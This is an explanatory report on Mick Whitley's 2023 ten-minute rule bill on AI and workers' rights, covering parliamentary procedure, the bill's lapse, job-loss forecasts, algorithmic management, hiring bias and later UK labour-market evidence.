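# Mick Whitley's May 2023 ten-minute rule speech on AI and workers

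## The speech, the ten-minute rule and what became of the bill

On 17 May 2023 Mick Whitley, then the Labour MP for Birkenhead, asked the House of Commons for permission to introduce a bill on artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill would have given workers and trade unions new rights over the AI systems that employers use. In the ten minutes allowed, Whitley argued that AI would make jobs scarcer, that software was already doing part of the work of managers, and that the law had not kept up. The bill never got past its introduction and lapsed that October.

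No MP spoke against the motion or forced a vote. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers’ Rights)* (2023), the official report of the debate, records "Question put and agreed to" immediately after the speech. Whitley and eleven other MPs put their names to the bill: Mike Amesbury, Richard Burgon, Ian Byrne, Kate Hollern, Kim Johnson, Rebecca Long Bailey, Andy McDonald, John McDonnell, Ian Mearns, Zarah Sultana and Jon Trickett. Whitley then presented it, which counted as its first reading, a formality without debate. It became Bill 309, with its second reading (the first debate on a bill's principle) scheduled for Friday 24 November 2023.

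### How the ten-minute rule works

None of this meant that the government supported the bill or that the House had examined it. A ten-minute rule bill is one that a backbench MP proposes in a short speech under the Commons' Standing Order No. 23. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022) sets out the steps. There is one slot each Tuesday and Wednesday, just after Question Time, and the party whips share out the slots according to each party's strength in the House. The MP gives at least five sitting days' notice, then speaks for up to ten minutes without interruption. One opponent may reply at similar length. If nobody opposes the bill, it is introduced without a vote. The MP then carries a "dummy bill" to the Clerk's table and names a day for second reading.

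At that point there need not be an actual bill. The Hansard Society notes that an MP who mainly wants publicity for an issue is unlikely to go to the trouble of having one printed. But a bill that is still unprinted at second reading can go no further.

Most never reach that stage because there is too little time. Government business fills the Commons timetable, and a session normally has only thirteen Fridays for backbenchers' bills. Twenty MPs chosen by ballot get priority. Even a bill that gets a debate is easy to block, as the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* explains. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can talk until the sitting ends. Stopping them takes the votes of 100 MPs, and that many are rarely present on a Friday. A bill that hasn't been reached when the main business ends can pass only if no MP objects.

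MPs introduced 86 ten-minute rule bills in the session of Whitley's speech, and none became law, according to the table in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*. The table's figures for 2010 to 2024 add up to five successes out of 806 bills. UK Parliament says these bills are often a chance to voice an opinion "rather than a serious attempt to get a bill passed".

Whitley's bill faced longer odds than most because of the calendar. The Commons had fixed the session's thirteen Fridays for private members' bills the previous summer. *Business of the House (private members’ Bills)* (2022), on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard, lists 24 March 2023 as the last of them, so all had passed before he spoke. A year into the session, the Hansard Society also reported that it was widely expected to end before a King's Speech in November. The House was therefore probably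 never going to be able to debate the bill on 24 November. Whitley told MPs that he was "realistic about its chances of becoming law" and hoped at least to begin "a much-needed conversation".

### Whitley and the road to the bill

Whitley came to the subject as a trade unionist. He had worked for the car maker Vauxhall Motors, where he became a union organiser, and was later a regional secretary of Unite, one of Britain's largest unions. He represented Birkenhead, a shipbuilding town, from 2019 to 2024.

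The proposals came largely from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. By March 2021 the TUC had published a report on workers' experience of AI and a manifesto, *Dignity at Work and the AI Revolution*, and Whitley drew on both.

He first put two of the manifesto's demands to a minister, the then Business Secretary Grant Shapps, on 7 December 2022, during a statement about compensation for sub-postmasters. The Post Office had wrongly pursued hundreds of them over false losses shown by its Horizon accounting software. Parallel Parliament's *Industrial Action* (2023), a page of Whitley's exchanges with Shapps, includes this one. Whitley said the scandal had exposed the dangers of using intrusive technology to monitor people at work. He asked for a legal duty on employers to consult unions before introducing AI, and for a right to human review of high-risk decisions.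 Shapps gave a friendly reply, saying there would be more such scandals if people trusted a computer's output without testing how it had been programmed. He said he would be interested to hear more and that "perhaps" Whitley could meet him or his junior minister, but he made no commitment.

The junior minister was Kevin Hollinrake, who answered for the government when Whitley opened a debate on AI and the labour market on 26 April 2023. The debate was held in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs can discuss a subject but not vote on it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023) records that Whitley began by warning of widespread unemployment, a growing divide "between the haves and the have-nots", and employers using AI to monitor and control their staff. He then said that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had written all of these opening paragraphs,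 and added that his researcher need not worry about losing his job just yet. He credited Luke Evans, the Conservative MP for Bosworth, as the first member to openly read AI-generated text into Hansard. According to Parallel Parliament, Hollinrake had also typed the question into ChatGPT.

It was a good stunt, though it also suggests that the case was already familiar. The generated paragraphs cover lost jobs and lost rights at work, the two grounds on which Whitley would argue three weeks later. The rest of the April speech was his own, and more pointed. He compared the coming disruption with the deindustrialisation of the 1980s and 1990s, which still affected Birkenhead, and attacked the government's March white paper, which set out its "pro-innovation" policy on AI regulation. He reminded Hollinrake of Shapps's interest in a duty to consult. He finished by announcing a ten-minute rule bill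 for 17 May and asking colleagues to back it.

### What Whitley said on 17 May

Whitley opened with the labour movement's birth in the first industrial revolution, then turned to the present one. He cited Sir Patrick Vallance, until recently the government's chief scientific adviser, who had told a Commons committee two weeks earlier that AI would be as far-reaching as the first industrial revolution. Whitley argued that policymakers had let the technology's progress go "unremarked upon" for too long and that the law needed to catch up.

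Whitley then briefly raised two dangers outside the workplace. He said that malign actors could use AI to spread misinformation, with serious consequences for national security, and that fraudsters could use it to imitate a bank or even a loved one. He did not return to either danger, and none of the provisions he later listed dealt with them.

He then cited a government-commissioned forecast of how many jobs AI might eliminate. If work was going to become scarcer, he said, the country would have to consider a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, in work or not) and invest in lifelong education. The bill would have done neither, as Whitley acknowledged the same day in *Workers need protection from expanding artificial intelligence*, an article for the left-wing daily the *Morning Star*. He told the Commons that the bill did not try to deal with every use and misuse of AI,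 and that he did not believe Parliament was yet capable of even beginning to.

The bill sought to protect people "working alongside AI in their shops, offices, factories and services". Whitley gave figures for how many British businesses had adopted AI, often without consulting or informing their staff. Drawing on the TUC's report, he described software that monitors, evaluates and manages workers, and complained that such systems had no empathy and could not put a person's behaviour in context. He then gave two examples of discrimination in hiring: an Amazon recruitment tool that had learned to mark down women, and disabled applicants who felt that an AI had judged them unfairly on their voices and facial expressions.

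After all this, Whitley said that he was "not opposed to artificial intelligence", and that it could improve health and economic growth and make work easier and more fulfilling. If he was a luddite, he said, it was "only in the truest meaning of that often-misunderstood word". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and their name has since become an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology. Whitley took it to mean someone who engages critically with technology instead of accepting it blindly.

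He spent the last few minutes on the bill. He named three principles: freedom from discrimination, a say in big decisions, and a right to understand how employers use workers' data. He then set out the main provisions, including the duty to consult, human review of high-risk decisions and a right to disconnect from work. He closed by calling for a "people-focused and rights-based approach", a phrase he had used in April with the two adjectives reversed. He did not mention the white paper in the speech, though he had criticised it in April and again in that day's *Morning Star*.

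### Whether the bill had a text

Whitley told the House he was sorry to have been "unable to print the Bill in time" and promised that it would be available shortly. It seems never to have appeared. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer who worked on AI, told Computer Weekly for its article *Worker-focused AI Bill introduced by backbench MP Mick Whitley* that the bill was still being drafted. Hansard's entry ends with "to be printed (Bill 309)", but this only records an order to print the bill.

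UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Workers' Rights) Bill* (2023), the official web page for Whitley's bill, lists the title, sponsor and stages but contains no bill text. It also lacks the "Current version of the Bill" entry found on UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), the page for a bill that did have a text, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced later that year.

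In April 2024 the TUC published its own full draft bill on AI at work. Its drafters, the barristers Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, said in Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI* that many had called for controls but nobody had previously "done the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation". They had an interest in saying so because they were launching their own bill, but they were also working with the TUC, whose manifesto Whitley had used, and would probably have known of an earlier text. Most likely, then, Bill 309 never existed as a finished document. The only sources for what it would have done are the speech and the *Morning Star* article, which briefly makes some of the same points.

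### How the bill ended

Within a month, Whitley had lost his bid to stand again for Labour in Birkenhead. A review of constituency boundaries had abolished the neighbouring seat of Wirral South and moved part of it into Birkenhead, so two sitting Labour MPs had to compete for one candidacy. On 16 June 2023 local members chose Alison McGovern, the MP for Wirral South. ITV News' *Merseyside Labour MP Mick Whitley hits out after losing reselection bid* (2023) carried a statement in which Whitley called the selection a "needless contest". He would stay in Parliament until the general election.

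Four days later Whitley discussed the bill in a Commons committee room, where the TUC and the campaign group Connected by Data had brought three workers to meet MPs: an Amazon warehouse worker from Coventry, a Royal Mail worker and a voice-over artist. Connected by Data described Whitley as "leading the development of" the bill, which again suggests that it was unfinished. He compared AI with health and safety, where he said legislation had driven improvements across the economy and voluntary measures could not be relied on. "You can't govern AI without legislation," he said. Damian Collins, a Conservative former technology minister, accepted that new laws might prove necessary but first wanted to know whether existing laws, including employment law, were enough. This exchange was closer to the conversation Whitley had asked for than anything on 17 May, when nobody replied to him.

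In September, with the session already well over a year long, the government offered backbenchers one extra Friday, 20 October. Its first plan would have let MPs move a bill forward to that day from a later date if it was in print by 18 September. The Conservative MP Sir Christopher Chope objected to this departure from normal practice and got that part removed, as his *Chris Secures Government Support For His Amendment* (2023) recounts. Whitley's bill was unlikely to benefit either way. Under the government's plan it would have needed a printed text, and under the normal rule nobody could bring it forward from 24 November. He could have introduced a second version with an earlier date, but there is no sign that he did.

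Parliament then closed the session on Thursday 26 October 2023, four weeks before the bill's second reading was due. Whitley's bill fell because prorogation, the formal end of a session, "brings to an end almost all business", according to UK Parliament's *Parliament prorogued ahead of State Opening* (2023). Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs) of the 2022-23 Session* lists the first reading on 17 May as the bill's last event.

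MPs never rejected the bill, and their only decision on it was to allow its introduction. Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology policy, wrongly lists it as "rejected" on 18 May 2023, the day after the speech, and gives the end of the session as the reason (*Bill to regulate the use of artificial intelligence technologies in the workplace*, 2023). The session, which had opened on 10 May 2022, did not end until 26 October 2023, according to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th October 2023* (2023).

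## The argument that AI will make jobs scarcer

Whitley's case about jobs took up only a few sentences of the speech. According to Hansard, he cited Sir Patrick Vallance's comparison with the industrial revolution, then research for the government's business department which suggested that AI could automate 7% of British jobs "out of existence within just five years", and 30% within 20 years. He argued that machines would increasingly do people's work "at a fraction of the price", so jobs would become scarcer. He therefore proposed a universal basic income and lifelong training.

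A basic income gives people something to live on if there is too little paid work to go round, whereas training helps someone who has lost a job find another, which only works if there are jobs to find. Whitley's reason for training was that few people could now count on a job for life, which concerns how often people change jobs, not how many jobs there are. The bill included neither measure, so an MP could have supported it while rejecting the forecast that AI will make jobs scarcer.

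### What Vallance told the committee

Vallance was more tentative than Whitley made him sound. On 3 May 2023 the Conservative MP Katherine Fletcher asked him which AI issues the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee should examine. He expected "a big impact on jobs" that "could be as big as the industrial revolution was", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). In his speech, Whitley said Vallance had warned that the AI revolution "will be every bit as far reaching".

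Vallance did not predict a shortage of work either. He said AI might leave lots of people without a job, or with jobs that only humans can do. In medicine, for instance, patients might get more time with their doctor. He said that in the industrial revolution economic output fell at first, while people moved into different jobs, and the benefit came later. He wanted the country to "get ahead of that" by working out which jobs and sectors AI would affect most and planning to retrain people. His evidence supports Whitley on training, but he did not mention a basic income in these answers.

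### Where the 7% and 30% came from

The business department commissioned the forecast from the consultancy PwC in 2019 and published it as *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on UK Employment* (2021). PwC used "AI" broadly, to include robots, drones and driverless vehicles.

PwC began with a workshop in July 2019, at which 13 experts considered 70 occupations ranging from chief executive to dishwasher. The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had used the same 70 in 2013 for their much-quoted estimate that up to 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. PwC first asked the experts whether digital technologies available within 20 years could automate most of an occupation's tasks. If an expert said yes, PwC asked when employers would adopt the technologies widely enough to maintain the same output without most of the people then doing the job.

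PwC counted an occupation as automatable if at least seven of the 13 agreed. By that test, six of the 70 occupations would be automatable within five years, 23 within ten and 37 within 20. PwC then trained a machine-learning model on these judgments and an international survey describing the tasks in over 200,000 jobs, and applied the model to the British jobs in the survey. The headline figures are the shares of existing jobs that the model gave a more than 70% probability of automation: around 7% over five years, 18% over ten and just under 30% over 20.

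Strictly, 7% is the share of jobs at high risk, not the share that will be lost. The two could differ, because some jobs above the 70% line would survive and some below it would go. PwC blurred this distinction by describing all the jobs above the line as ones that AI "could" displace. It applied the percentages to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) total of about 32.4 million people in work in 2018, which gave around 2.2 million jobs over five years and 9 million over 20. Whitley's "could be automated out of existence" is a fair paraphrase of PwC's wording. PwC asked readers to focus on the broad trends rather than the specific numbers.

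The five-year figure was particularly sensitive to how many experts had to agree. When PwC also ran the model requiring agreement from nine of the 13 experts instead of seven, only two occupations counted as automatable within five years, meter readers and switchboard operators. The estimate of jobs displaced in that time fell from 2.2 million to almost none, and the ten- and 20-year figures fell by about a third.

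The forecast was also old by the time Whitley used it. The experts were looking ahead from July 2019, so their five years ran to about the middle of 2024. Listeners in May 2023 would have thought he meant 2028.

### The jobs that AI might create

Whitley's more serious omission was PwC's assumption that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. PwC expected higher productivity to raise incomes, and people to spend much of the extra money on services that are hard to automate, such as health and personal care. It had rejected the conclusion that Whitley drew from its figures, and concluded instead that AI "should not cause mass technological unemployment".

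Whitley mentioned only job losses in his May speech, though he had also cited predicted gains in the April debate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market* (Parallel Parliament, 2023) shows that he cited PwC research then, which predicted new jobs in health, education, and science and technology, alongside "devastating" losses in manufacturing, transport and public administration.

PwC's study doesn't prove him wrong, though, because PwC assumed the balance between lost and new jobs rather than finding it. It made that assumption because its earlier modelling had pointed the same way, other studies fell on both sides, and British employment was at a record high after decades of computerisation. It also tried alternatives. In one, job creation was 40% below displacement after five years and 30% below after ten, before catching up by the twentieth. On PwC's percentages, that means a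 net loss of nearly 3% of jobs after five years and more than 5% after ten, or roughly 900,000 and 1.75 million. In another, creation stayed 25% below displacement throughout, which would leave 7% fewer jobs after 20 years. Whitley could have cited these as possibilities.

The disagreement is about what sort of technology AI is. PwC assumed "narrow" systems that automate particular tasks, and thought it very unlikely that machines would take on most human functions within 20 years. It also argued that people would always keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of work. This means that even if machines were better at everything, it would still make economic sense for people to do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But the principle does not guarantee good wages, and Whitley's remark about machines working for a fraction of the price is a reason to worry about pay.

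The premise that AI is narrow looks much weaker than it did in 2019. The government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) cites a test on more than 1,300 professional tasks that took experts seven hours on average. The best model matched or beat the experts' work in nearly half of cases. The tasks were digital and clearly specified, and real jobs are messier, but the test covered far more than a narrow set of routines.

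### Birkenhead and the minister's reply

Whitley had made a better argument in April, which holds even if the total number of jobs does not fall. He compared the effects of AI with deindustrialisation in places like Birkenhead, and said the people behind that policy had believed in doing nothing for the communities it harmed. He wanted guaranteed support for the places and industries that AI hit hardest, including a stronger social security system. His plan also included a basic income and retraining.

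PwC's findings support this argument better than the one about scarcity. PwC expected AI's net effect on jobs to be better in London and the South East than in some cities in northern England and the Midlands, although it did not think the regional gaps were very large. It also warned that displaced manual workers might struggle to find similar work. New jobs for nurses and solicitors would keep the national total up without helping these workers much.

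Kevin Hollinrake, replying for the government, mostly talked about the total number of jobs. In Parallel Parliament's record of his speech, he called AI potentially "a net creator of jobs". He said earlier technologies had never put "swathes of people" out of work and had tended to create jobs in other sectors. He cited a World Economic Forum estimate that robotics, automation and AI would displace 85 million jobs worldwide by 2025 and create 97 million. He also pointed to 3,000 new wind-turbine jobs in Hull with a starting salary of £32,000. He listed government spending on computing education and skills courses, so he and Whitley agreed about training, at least in principle. He did not discuss the idea of a basic income.

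The Forum's estimate was a weak answer to an MP worried about Birkenhead. A worldwide gain of 12 million jobs could still leave Britain, and certainly a single town, with fewer jobs. The estimate's deadline has now passed, but employment totals cannot show whether it was right, because they combine the effects of AI with those of everything else. In January 2026 the government still listed measuring the new jobs that might offset displacement as a gap in its evidence. Hollinrake's account of history was also too optimistic. A week later, Vallance told MPs that the industrial revolution had brought a slump before the benefits.

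### British jobs by late 2026

The January assessment came out as ministers launched the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a cross-government team that will research and monitor AI's effects on the economy and jobs. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reported that a panel of business and trade union experts would support it. This is at least a start on the preparation Whitley had called for. But when an MP asked what the Department for Work and Pensions expected, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, replied that the department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, according to PoliticsHome. She added that the government was planning for a range of outcomes.

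The assessment's main finding on jobs was that hiring had fallen faster in occupations more exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI could in theory perform or assist with. The consultancy McKinsey found that British job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, compared with 21% in the least exposed. Klein Teeselink's King's College London working paper also found that adverts for exposed jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT, mainly for well-paid ones, but returned to their original level after about 20 months.

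Officials did not conclude that AI was responsible. Employers in an exposed occupation may not use AI, and only about one firm in five used it or planned to. Many exposed industries, such as finance, are also sensitive to interest rates, which began rising before ChatGPT was released. The assessment cites Danish research that found that AI adoption had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours. Hospitality, where exposure to AI is fairly low, accounted for 53% of the jobs Britain lost between October 2024 and August 2025.

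Newer figures show the same pattern, but the cause is still uncertain. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, used data up to early 2026. Online job adverts had fallen by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. The sharpest falls were in customer service (23%) and administrative work (22%). This is the nearest thing to a confirmation of PwC's forecast that sales and customer service would suffer the most displacement in the first five years, with heavy losses in administration soon after. But employers had also hired too many people after the pandemic, got used to remote working, and faced higher minimum wages and payroll taxes. Schlicht judged it "premature" to attribute the fall to AI with any confidence.

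PwC's projection for software has been less accurate so far. It projected 24% more jobs for programmers and software developers over 20 years, but the January assessment reports that the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024 alone, though again it does not attribute the fall to AI.

Job adverts measure hiring, but Whitley's claim was about the number of jobs, and the evidence on that so far goes against him. *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, published by the newsletter britishprogress, analysed ONS survey data up to March 2026 and found that AI-exposed occupations had gained a small number of jobs. Employment had fallen by 2% to 4% in the least exposed occupations, such as bricklaying, scaffolding and refuse collection.

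The national totals have barely moved. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), released in October, describes the labour market as "broadly flat" this year. Vacancies were falling, mainly at smaller firms, which continued to suggest that higher labour costs might be holding back recruitment. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, puts the employment rate for July to September at 75.4%, up slightly from 75.1% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026) also reports the ONS's caution that changes to its survey make short-term movements less certain.

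Young people are doing worse. About a million in Britain are not in education, employment or training, the highest level since 2013. Vigar quotes the economist Helen Gray, who partly blames the decline of hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job. The two sectors have lost 140,000 jobs in a year.

At the end of 2019, a few months after its workshop, PwC put the employment rate at 76.5%. If 7% of jobs had since disappeared without being replaced, the rate would have fallen by about five percentage points. It is only about one point lower, and there was a pandemic in between, so jobs have not become scarce overall. The steady total is much weaker evidence about whether 7% of jobs were displaced, since PwC expected new jobs to make up for the lost ones. But so few firms were using AI even in 2025 that it is unlikely to have displaced anything like 2.2 million jobs by the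 middle of 2024. The 30% forecast runs to about 2039. A weak market for new recruits might be an early sign of that displacement, but an ordinary downturn would look the same.

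## The argument about monitoring, management and hiring by algorithm

Whitley devoted more of the speech to people who keep their jobs but are managed partly by software. This is usually called algorithmic management, which means using software to do or support a manager's work, such as allocating shifts or scoring performance. In *‘Technology managing people’*, a commentary on the TUC report that Whitley relied on, the labour-law scholar Joe Atkinson observed that most of the debate about AI and work had been about automation. He called employers' use of AI to manage staff an "often overlooked" effect.

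### From data to decision

Algorithmic management starts with data about the worker. A delivery van can transmit its speed and position, a call-centre phone system logs the length of every call and break, and customers leave ratings. Software then turns the data into outputs such as a score, a rota or a warning that someone is falling behind. It may apply a fixed rule, such as flagging anyone who has been absent a certain number of times, or use a statistical model trained on past cases. A manager then acts on the result, or the system does so by itself.

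The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, distinguishes algorithmic management, in which software typically advises a human manager, from solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement. Algorithmic management can turn into solely automated decision-making if the manager simply approves whatever the software recommends.

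It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether an algorithm is making a decision or only informing it. Brian Palmer of Amazon acknowledged to MPs that the company could dismiss an employee who had three productivity flags on its system, according to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023). Amazon later wrote that this answer was not fully correct. The committee accepted that the algorithms did not make the decision, but thought they clearly helped to identify poor performance.

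*Technology managing people* (2020), the TUC report that Whitley praised in the speech, gives an example of a misleading score. A monitoring system marked down a driver in the Lake District for high revs and braking, which the hills made unavoidable. The readings were presumably accurate, but the system took no account of the road. When the TUC's Mary Towers described this kind of case to Computer Weekly, she added a "sharp turn" that the landscape might require.

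Whitley did not use this example, though it fits his complaint that software lacks empathy and cannot put behaviour in context. In a similar case, a worker told the TUC that automated software had triggered a sickness review without taking account of the explanations in doctors' notes or that some absences were authorised. Amazon delivery drivers have complained that cameras in their vans penalise them for glancing at their mirrors, according to Jalopnik's *Amazon's AI Driver Attention Cameras Are Denying Drivers Bonuses*.

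Crude rules and missing information explain these cases better than a lack of empathy does. A better rule could exempt authorised absences, and map data could explain the revs. The systems that workers described in 2020 seem to have run largely on counts and thresholds, whereas a language model can now read a doctor's note if the employer supplies it. A human manager can ask the driver what happened, but the software would need more information about people's health or movements, which would worsen the loss of privacy that Whitley also complained about.

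One union representative told the TUC that managers answered complaints by calling the outcome "a system decision", and another said that employers assumed AI was flawless. Andrew Pakes of the union Prospect told the committee that the problem to fix was management practice and how employers applied the technology. His view counts against blaming the software itself, but it still supports rules on how employers use it.

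### What the TUC's research can show

Whitley called the TUC's report "perhaps the most comprehensive and insightful study" of AI's impact on workers ever conducted in Britain. The report came out in November 2020 and combined two of the TUC's own surveys with an opinion poll. Parallel Parliament records Whitley saying in the April debate that the TUC had surveyed "thousands of workers", which is true only if the poll is included.

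The TUC's survey of workers drew 940 responses between July and September 2020, and a separate survey drew 118 from union representatives. Unions circulated both to their members. Most respondents were union members, and far more of the workers came from education than from any other sector. The TUC says that neither survey is representative. People with a grievance about monitoring were probably also more inclined to reply.

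The survey asked workers whether technology had made or informed various decisions about them. A quarter of those who answered said it had done so for holidays, 22% for managing absence, 15% for ratings, and 14% each for allocating work and timetabling shifts. Far fewer said so for the most serious decisions, with 6% for starting a disciplinary process and 3% for ending or withdrawing someone's work. "Technology" is broad enough that it might include an online system for booking leave, and software that informs a decision has not necessarily replaced the manager.

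Workers can also be unaware of the software their employer uses. In the TUC's survey, 89% of those asked said that the AI tools it covered might be in use at their workplace without their knowledge, or that they weren't sure. The TUC concluded that the technologies were very likely far more widespread than its results suggested. That may be right, but the answers show only that workers did not know whether their employer used the tools.

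The poll is stronger evidence. BritainThinks, a research company, questioned 2,133 workers in England and Wales, and the TUC says the results were weighted to match the working population. Only 31% agreed that their workplace consulted staff when it introduced new technologies, and 29% said the same about new forms of monitoring. This supports Whitley's claim that employers too often fail to consult, although some workers who did not agree may not have known whether their employer had consulted staff. About half of the union representatives in the TUC's survey had taken part in a consultation. In the poll, 75% wanted the law to make employers consult and agree with workers before starting any new monitoring, which goes further than the duty to consult that Whitley proposed.

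The TUC was campaigning for new rights and chose the poll's questions, some of which were worded in its favour. For instance, 60% of those polled agreed that using technology to make decisions about people at work could increase unfair treatment "unless carefully regulated", a condition that makes the statement hard to disagree with. But the TUC also published answers that did not help its case: 54% were comfortable with the current level of monitoring at their work, and 37% saw a benefit in having a fair record of what happened there.

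On privacy, 27% of workers in the TUC's survey said their employer screened their communications. One described software that checked for banned phrases and had flagged highly confidential information in private emails. The evidence that work was entering home life is thinner and comes mostly from individual comments. Workers had to put work apps on their own phones, and a representative of the public-service union UNISON said employers sometimes expected staff to keep a device on all the time for changes to the rota. The survey took place during the pandemic, when many people were working from home, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the software from the effect of home working.

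Whitley could have cited a less partisan source, the report that the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee had published less than four weeks before the speech. Conservatives held six of the committee's eleven seats, though Andy McDonald, one of the bill's backers, was a member. The committee welcomed AI at work but concluded that employers "all too often" introduced it without involving workers in decisions about how to use it and for what purpose. It had also found that Royal Mail tracked postal workers through their handheld devices, used the data to discipline individuals, and posted comparisons of their speeds on workplace notice boards. The committee referred this to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law.

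### How many businesses use AI

Whitley's figures for the spread of AI are accurate. Capital Economics' *AI activity in UK businesses* (2022), a study for the government, estimated that 68% of large companies, 34% of medium-sized ones and 15% of small ones had adopted at least one AI technology. The average for all businesses was also 15%, because small firms are so numerous. The survey behind the study covered 2,019 private businesses, 601 of them large, according to Princeton University's catalogue entry for the data, *Artificial Intelligence Activity in UK Businesses, 2021*.

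But these figures do not measure how many businesses used AI to manage people. Capital Economics counted technologies such as data analysis, language processing, image processing and AI hardware, whatever the company used them for. Its count would include a firm that used AI only to analyse its sales, but not one that disciplined its drivers on the basis of a simple speed log. Whitley moved straight from the adoption figures to the TUC's findings on monitoring, so listeners could easily have taken the figures as a measure of monitoring.

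Whitley was right that adoption would grow. The latest official survey is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026), published in October. Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that AI use had doubled in a year, from 16% of businesses to 32%.

A separate ONS business survey shows a steadier rise in AI use among firms with at least ten employees, from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Its figure for firms with 250 or more employees is 49%, well below the 68% that Whitley quoted for large companies. The two surveys list different technologies and cover different industries (the ONS leaves out finance, among others), so the lower figure doesn't show that large companies have given up AI.

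Most of this use does not look like algorithmic management. In the previous official survey, the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 85% of businesses using AI used it to process language and generate text. The ONS found that only 10% of adopters with ten or more employees used AI extensively. More than half of working people now say they use AI for work or education, so for many of them it is a tool they use rather than a system used to supervise them. These figures do not measure how many also have software scoring their work.

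### Amazon's tool and the disabled applicants

Whitley also argued that AI reproduces human prejudice when employers use it to choose staff. His main example was an Amazon tool that marked down women after learning that most previous recruits were men. He said that it "had been used to sift through the CVs of job applicants" before Amazon scrapped it.

The TUC, drawing on a Reuters report, explains how the bias arose. Amazon wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates. Its team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models gave little weight to skills that nearly every IT applicant had, such as the ability to write computer code. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", so the software preferred men without being programmed to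 do so.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. The TUC says Amazon shut the project down before using the tool in recruitment, which contradicts Whitley's "had been used". Reuters had reported in 2018 that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. So the tool may have influenced some searches, but there is no evidence that it decided who got a job.

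The source of the disabled applicants' case, which Whitley attributed to the TUC, is harder to trace. *Technology managing people* discusses the danger of judging people by their voices and faces in connection with HireVue, an American company whose software assessed recorded video interviews. But it quotes experts rather than applicants. Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea argued that the method "massively discriminates" against many people whose disabilities affect their face or voice, including deaf and blind people and stroke survivors. Whitley may have taken the applicants' complaints from another TUC publication.

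The experts' reasoning is persuasive. If software learns what a good candidate looks and sounds like mainly from people without disabilities, it is likely to misjudge someone whose face moves differently after a stroke. But this is an argument about how a system is likely to behave, which is weaker evidence than a test of its results. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, so this part of the example was out of date by the time of the speech. Few workers knew they had encountered such systems. In the 2020 poll, 1% reported facial or speech recognition during hiring, and 7% reported software that screened CVs.

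Single cases like these show that a fault is possible and how it arises, but not how common it is or whether the software is worse than the recruiters it assists. The TUC itself accepted that well-designed algorithms could reduce human bias. However, a flawed model can affect everyone who applies, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants that person assesses.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, citing research by a government advisory body, told the select committee that targeted job advertising had proved biased. Young women had not seen adverts for science and technology jobs, and Asian men were more likely to see ones for taxi driving. People can't easily complain about an advert they never saw. Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, explained to the committee that AI predicts from existing data and so tends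 to prefer the kind of candidate who has succeeded before. Amazon's problem was an example of this. But the committee also heard from the Association of Professional Staffing Companies that recruiters often screened candidates with simpler algorithms instead of "genuine AI", and that humans oversaw the process.

### How much monitoring there is now

In 2026 the government adopted a wider term, "workplace monitoring technologies", for digital tools that collect, track, analyse or make decisions from data about workers, with or without AI. This term fits the TUC's evidence better than Whitley's "AI" does, because many of the workers' complaints were about records that don't require AI, such as when people log in or how long they spend on a break.

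The UK government reported in July 2026 that one in three organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity, citing a 2025 survey of managers. It described this as a rise from one in five employers in 2023 research by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The comparison is shaky because the ICO seems to have asked workers, not employers. The government also refers to people in the ICO's research who "suspected" that their workplace used monitoring, which suggests this. Managers are more likely than workers to know what software the company has installed, so their figure could be higher even if monitoring had not increased.

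Other estimates since the pandemic range from 20% to 85%. The government attributes this range to differences in definitions, the technologies and sectors covered, and how much people know about what their employer is doing. Earlier figures show how much the definition alone can matter. Prospect told the select committee that one in five British workers was subject to surveillance software. In the TUC's 2020 poll, 53% had experienced at least one form of monitoring, but the list included CCTV, the most common form, so someone working in a shop with only a camera over the till would count. By 2022, according to the TUC, 60% of workers believed they had been subject to some form of surveillance or monitoring.

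Monitoring appears to be most common in ride-hailing, delivery and logistics. The government says it is spreading to other sectors, such as retail, but concludes that its precise extent is unclear. Whitley's claim that monitoring was increasing is plausible, but no consistent series of figures confirms it.

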